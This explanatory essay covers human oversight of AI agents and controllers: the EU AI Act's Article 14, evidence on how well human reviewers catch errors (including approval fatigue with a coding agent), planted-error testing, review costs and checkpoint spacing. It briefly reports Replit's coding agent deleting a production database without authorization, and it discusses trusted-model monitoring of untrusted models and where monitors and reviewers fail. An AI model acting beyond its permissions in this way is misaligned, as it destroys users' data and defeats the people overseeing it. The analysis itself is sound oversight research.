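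The employee was partly to blame. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and a driver watching the road might have braked. But according to Chiodo and colleagues, both criminal and civil liability fell on her, despite allegations about Uber's technology and safety culture. They use the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a system in this way. Even if someone must answer for the result, that does not justify choosing whoever sits nearest to the stop button. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organizations using AI agents assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully.

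Giving people more influence also has a drawback. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If a driver picks one of three routes, her part in the result is clear, but she may have no idea how the computer found them. If she and the computer plan the journey through dozens of questions, she understands more of the process, but nobody can easily tell which answer led her onto a flooded road. For such cases, they suggest that courts look to British asbestos litigation, where courts divided liability among employers according to each worker's exposure, although nobody could show which employer had caused the disease.

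### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organization that uses it, or do both.

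The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

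Article 14 requires human confirmation of individual decisions only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

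| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, for example in employment or law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the EU product laws in Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. An adaptive controller's exemption may depend on whether the changes it makes to itself count as significant changes to its design.

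The 2026 regulation also moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, out of the group that Article 14 covers directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. A program that orders stock for a warehouse is probably not high-risk.

### Whether automatic checks alone could comply

Proofs and automatic monitors alone could not satisfy Article 14, because it requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system during use. A provider who verified a controller perfectly but gave nobody the means to understand, override or stop it would still break the rule.

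Automatic checks can still carry out much of the oversight. A runtime monitor can detect the anomalies that the overseer has to address, and a verified fallback can bring the system to the safe state that the stop function requires. Outside the biometric case, the controller can act without prior human approval, as long as the overseer can intervene.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that oversight is not "effective" if a person can only let the machine continue or stop it. The list of abilities supports this view, since stopping the system is only one item on it. They also recommend involved interaction, with repeated questions to the person. The text does not require this, and there is no time for it in a car that decides ten times a second. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.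 A case under the EU's data protection law suggests that judges may consider more than a system's formal design. As Chiodo and colleagues recount it, courts treated the credit-scoring system of the German company SCHUFA as if people only monitored it, although its design left them a final choice.

The power to override can also conflict with a safety proof. Wan and colleagues' guarantee for runtime assurance holds only if no command can bypass the check, so it does not cover what happens after an overseer overrules the monitor. The designers of Auto GCAS accepted this when they let pilots switch the system off. Another design would let the overseer stop the controller or choose a different permitted action, but not force through an action the monitor had refused. Whether this design would comply with Article 14 depends partly on whether the monitor's refusal counts as "output" that the overseer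 must be able to override, which the article does not specify.

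## How well people perform as reviewers, and which cases to send them

A law can require that somebody be able to overrule a controller, but this helps only if that person notices when the controller is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. Researchers have tested how well people do this mostly in experiments where a program gives advice and a person makes the final choice.

### When a person improves on the program

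*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the program alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expresses differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary.

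| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

The programs helped people, but on average an organization would have got better results by using only the person or only the program, whichever was better.

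Two of the tasks used the same interface, and the program in each was right 73 percent of the time. In one, people identified birds in photographs. They were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the program. In the other, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the program, which was worse than the program alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the program.

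Hobbs and Li describe a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers. The winner was an amateur with three fairly weak laptops and software that was not the most advanced. He had trained with the programs until he knew their weaknesses.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative systems, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The result is more credible because it agrees with the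 earlier analysis, which people carried out.

In the newer analysis, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This supports sending reviewers selected cases instead of having them recheck everything. However, this is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed the division in advance, which is too few to establish whether dividing the work improves results.

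Both analyses measure average performance, which is an imperfect measure of safety because an accuracy score counts a missed danger and a needless objection equally. A reviewer who lowers the average may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster. But the averages do show that nobody can assume a human override improves a controller's decisions.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Reviewers of a controller may have to approve hundreds of harmless actions before they see a harmful one. The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93 percent of the requests according to an earlier figure quoted in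 Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic ran a more informative test, using commands known to be dangerous. According to the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, caught 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize.

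Adding these reviewers to the classifier would achieve little. The classifier missed 116 commands. If people also caught 13.6 percent of those, they would stop 16 more and raise the total caught from 89 to 90.5 percent, but they would have to review every command the classifier allowed.

Hightower (2026) reports that the classifier replaced approval requests by default on several plans from August 14. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, because it says that business-plan users who adopted the classifier deliver about 25 percent more code changes. A detection rate means little without the rate of false blocks, because a classifier that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Still, a modest bias in the test would not close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent.

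According to Hyrax, the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so this figure shows attention but not skill in recognizing danger. It still suggests that people review better when a system asks them a few substantial questions.

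### Less practice and harder cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Li and colleagues summarize it, automation takes away operators' opportunities to practice and leaves them the hardest exceptions. Suppose the warehouse manager used to place 50 orders a year. The controller now places 49 of them and refers one to her, in the week when a supplier goes bankrupt. She faces a harder decision with less recent experience of how orders affect stock. Improving the controller makes this worse, because it will refer fewer and stranger cases.

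Reviewers can err by trusting a program too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a program's output even when it is wrong. Hobbs and Li report that people generally start by assuming that automation is perfect and quickly lose trust after any mistake. They add that an operator may rely on automation more when overloaded. A reviewer's accuracy therefore depends on her own ability, the program's recent record, and how much other work she has.

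Li and colleagues cite Ben Green's 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* as questioning legal requirements for human oversight that lack validated ways for people and programs to work together. For example, a rule may require a caseworker to review every benefit decision an algorithm proposes, even though nobody has shown that caseworkers correct its mistakes with the information and time they are given. If they don't, the rule delays decisions and provides someone to blame without making the decisions better.

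Such rules can serve purposes besides accuracy. A claimant may be entitled to an explanation from a person, and someone must answer for the decision. These are good reasons to keep the caseworker, but they don't show that she will catch the algorithm's errors. An agency that counts on her to catch them may put a less reliable algorithm into use than it otherwise would. The same applies to the companies in the interview study that relied on a person to verify their agents' output.

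### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An ordinary record of reviews cannot show how good a reviewer is. If she rejects two actions in a month, she may have caught the only two harmful ones or two out of fifty. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, therefore counts human review as a safeguard only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload. The tester mixes actions known to be wrong with ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewer stops. The framework asks for these measurements:

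- the share of planted errors that the reviewer detects
- the share of wrong recommendations that she approves, which measures automation bias
- the share of correct recommendations that she rejects
- the time she spends on each case, and her workload
- how quickly she passes on a problem, compared with how soon the harm would begin.

The reviewer must also have the authority to block or reverse the action. Without it, her oversight counts as refuted under the framework, however many errors she notices. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, measurements made by the team that runs the system are not enough.

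The tester has to set the pass mark before the test and compare it with the low end of the confidence range for the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors. Her score is 80 percent, but the tester can be 95 percent confident only that she catches at least about 60 percent of such errors. If she caught 160 of 200, her score would be the same, but that lower limit would rise to about 75 percent.

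Such a test takes many hours if the workload is realistic. If one action in a thousand is harmful and each review takes 3 minutes, a reviewer sees a harmful action about once in 50 hours of work. She would probably be far more alert in a test where every fifth case is wrong. A test with 20 planted errors takes 100 hours (2,000 reviews) if one case in a hundred is wrong, and 1,000 hours at the realistic rate of one in a thousand. Most organizations will have to compromise, but they should avoid short tests, because the coding-agent users would have looked more than three times as good in their first few requests as they did after fifty.

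Srivastava acknowledges that such tests are costly and that people can game them. Reviewers may learn to recognize planted cases, for instance if they always involve the same invented customer. Testers can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, so the score may overstate how well reviewers catch unfamiliar ones. The software must also keep a planted action from taking effect when a reviewer approves it.

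Srivastava says that nobody has validated his framework empirically, and none of its seven hypotheses has been tested. But the case for measuring reviewers does not depend on the rest of the framework. Li and colleagues also conclude that the effect of a human check has to be measured in the setup where people will use it. Planted errors may also give reviewers some of the practice that automation takes away.

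### What review costs

The detection rate matters because it determines whether a company should pay people to review everything, review selected cases, or let a program decide. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and each review takes 3 minutes. People who review everything detect 60 percent of the harmful actions. An automatic check flags 200 actions, including 9 of the harmful ones. People who review only the flagged actions detect 80 percent of the harmful actions they see, because harmful actions make up about one in 22 of their cases instead of one in a thousand. Both groups wrongly reject 1 percent of the harmless actions they review. Both detection rates are higher than those of the coding-agent users.

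| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 500 hours | 4 | about 100 |
| People review the 200 flagged actions | 10 hours | 2.8 | about 2 |
| The check blocks all 200 | none | 1 | 191 |
| People review 200 flagged actions, but a weaker check flags only 5 of the 10 harmful ones | 10 hours | 6 | about 2 |

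In the second arrangement, the check misses one harmful action and reviewers miss 20 percent of the nine it flags, so 2.8 get through in total. This is safer than full review and takes a fiftieth of the time. Full review would need more than 60 people working eight hours a day.

With the weaker check, five of the ten harmful actions never reach a reviewer and she misses one of the other five, which is worse than reviewing everything. When reviewers see only flagged actions, the overall detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the check flags multiplied by the share of those that reviewers detect. To beat full review, it must exceed 0.6. It is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the good check and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 with the weaker one. If reviewers detect 80 percent of the harmful actions they see, the check has to flag at least 8 of the 10.

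The result also depends on how well the reviewers detect harmful actions. If they detect only 60 percent of the flagged ones, 4.6 harmful actions get through each day, slightly more than under full review. This matters because a score of 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of 60 percent.

Blocking every flagged action is the safest choice in the table, but it stops 191 harmless actions to prevent an extra 1.8 harmful ones. Ignoring wages and reviewers' false rejections, it is worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than about 106 times as much as stopping a harmless one. A bank might accept that for large transfers to new accounts, but a shop probably wouldn't for $10 refunds.

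The company also has to find out whether its check is the good one or the weak one. It can't learn which harmful actions the check misses by reviewing only the flagged ones. A random daily sample of 200 unflagged actions would include a harmful one about once every 10 days with the weak check and once every 49 days with the good one, and the auditor might overlook it. A much quicker method is to run the check on a set of actions known to be harmful, which is the planted-error test applied to a program.

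Li and colleagues cite experiments on a similar arrangement, in which researchers used a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits to oversee a stronger model they did not trust, and safety improved. This supports combining an automatic check with selective human review, although it does not show that any particular check flags enough cases.

### Which cases to send to a person

Reversibility is the easiest criterion for human review to write into a rule. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those that software can undo automatically, those that take effort or compensation to undo, and those that nobody can undo. The organization then chooses a class, and a person must approve actions in that class and in any class that is harder to undo. Li and colleagues likewise call for a check before any irreversible action. They mention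 Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database without authorization while nobody was supposed to change the code.

Engineers can also move an action into a safer class by running the agent's tools in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from damaging anything outside it. This reduces the need for review, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because engineers have to configure each new capability.

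Review time includes waiting in the queue as well as thinking. One reviewer who takes 3 minutes per case can handle 20 an hour, so if 60 cases arrive within an hour, the last one waits about two hours. An action can go to a person only if the system can hold it that long without causing harm. Otherwise a program has to block the action or hand control to a fallback, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does, and a person can review the decision afterwards.

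The reviewer must also be able to add information that the check doesn't have. She can help if she can phone the supplier, inspect the damaged roof, or say what the company wants. The university researcher who exposed the invented quotation in the Deloitte report also needed a source outside the report.

These considerations can point in different directions, so it helps to apply them together:

| Proposed action | Can anyone undo it? | Time before harm | What a person can add | Who decides |
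|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the weekly order from 100 to 110 units | Yes, until dispatch | Days | Nothing | The check |
| Double the order although sales are steady | Yes, for a fee | Days | The supplier's holiday dates | The manager |
| Destroy stock that a sensor reports as spoiled | No | Days | A look at the stock | A worker on site |
| Accelerate the car near an obstacle | No | Under a second | Nothing in time | The monitor and its fallback |

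When either a person or a program could decide, the evidence from the 106 experiments suggests giving the final say to whichever does better on that kind of case. An organization can find out which does better by testing both on the same cases. A change to the controller's goal still needs the manager's approval, whichever does better.

### How far apart to place checks

Some tasks consist of many steps, none of which seems to need a reviewer by itself. A coding agent may go through a hundred cycles of editing, testing and retrying, and a small error in one cycle can spoil the rest. Li and colleagues derive how many steps the agent may take between checkpoints:

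1. Let p be the lowest probability that a step is correct, given that all the steps before it were correct.
2. The probability that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least p^L.
3. Choose a target τ for this probability and require p^L ≥ τ.
4. Taking logarithms gives L ln p ≥ ln τ. Because ln p is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so L ≤ ln τ / ln p.

The longest permitted stretch is this value rounded down to a whole number:

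L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋.

For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, ln τ / ln p = 0.693/0.0513 ≈ 13.5, so L* is 13: 0.95¹³ is about 0.513, while 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.488, which is below the target. If p rises to 0.99, L* is 68. If p stays at 0.95 but τ rises to 0.9, L* is 2, so a check has to follow every two steps.

The formula assumes that each stretch starts from a correct state and that the bound p holds for every history the agent might encounter, as long as all earlier steps were correct. It does not require the steps to be independent. A step counts as correct only if it has not caused irreversible damage. The formula counts a mistake as a failure even if the agent corrects it in a later step, so the true chance of success may be higher.

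Engineers also have to measure p, the probability that a step is correct. If steps are independent, they need to observe 59 correct steps in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 0.95. They may have to repeat the measurement every time an adaptive controller updates, because the update may change p.

A target of 0.5 is also a weak one. It permits almost half of all stretches to contain an error when they reach the checkpoint, so nearly everything depends on the check. Let q be the lowest probability that the check finds and corrects such an error. A task of 100 steps has 8 checkpoints, counting the one at the end, and the probability that an error remains after at least one of them is at most

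1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L)q]⁸.

Li and colleagues use q = 0.99, which gives an upper bound of 3.8 percent. With the detection rates from the cost comparison, the same formula gives 56 percent for reviewers who correct 80 percent of errors and 82 percent for those who correct 60 percent. The actual risk may be lower, but bounds this high offer little assurance. The formula also assumes that reviewers never make correct work wrong, but the people judging hotel reviews evidently did.

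With q = 0.99, a single check at the end of the 100 steps would have a bound of only 1 percent, but Li and colleagues caution that the two bounds cannot rank the plans. The 1 percent figure leaves out errors at earlier points, and it holds only if a reviewer can repair a hundred steps of work as reliably as thirteen. A late check also cannot restore a deleted database, so an irreversible step needs its own check whatever L* is.

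### Warning the operator in time

Fixed spacing suits work that can pause, but a moving car cannot stop every 13 steps for a review. It has to recognize in advance when it will need its driver. A different group, Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, showed how a program can construct a controller that does this from a written requirement. They set four conditions:

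- The controller decides whether to call the driver only from what has already happened.
- It calls the driver as rarely as possible.
- It gives the warning at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the time the driver needs to respond.
- It drives correctly until the warning, and for another T − 1 steps after it.

In their example, a car has to follow another car along a road divided into squares. It can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. A third car may pull in between them, blocking both the view and the way forward. No controller can prevent that, so no fully automatic controller can guarantee that the car will always keep the one it is following in sight.

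When a requirement is impossible to guarantee in this way, there is a *counterstrategy*, a way for the surroundings to behave that makes the controller fail no matter what it does. Here it is a sequence of moves by the other two cars. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) explains how the controller compares the other cars' movements with the counterstrategy while driving. If the third car stays in its lane, the movements do not match and the controller can leave the driver alone. If they match, the controller warns the driver while the unsafe state is still the required number of steps away.

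If the car makes ten decisions a second and its driver needs two seconds to take over, T is 20, and the controller must be able to drive safely for 19 steps after the warning. The Uber test car warned its employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, which would be two steps at that rate. A controller that met these conditions could not have waited that long if its model included the pedestrian.

Earlier warnings are more likely to be unnecessary, because the other cars have more time to do something harmless. The method therefore weighs the probability that a failure would follow against the burden of involving the driver. For safety, T has to be long enough for nearly all drivers to respond, including those who have not touched the wheel for an hour. If T were the average response time, many drivers would be too slow.

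The guarantee ends when the driver is supposed to have taken over. The method assumes that she does and places no limits on how she then drives, so the car needs a fallback controller that can stop it if she is asleep. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption of a perfect operator. Its example is a partly autonomous drone that watches a road network under a person's remote control, and its method allows for uncertainty and imperfection in how the person and drone interact. Such a plan is only as reliable as its figures for the operator's performance, which have to come from tests of real operators at their normal workload.
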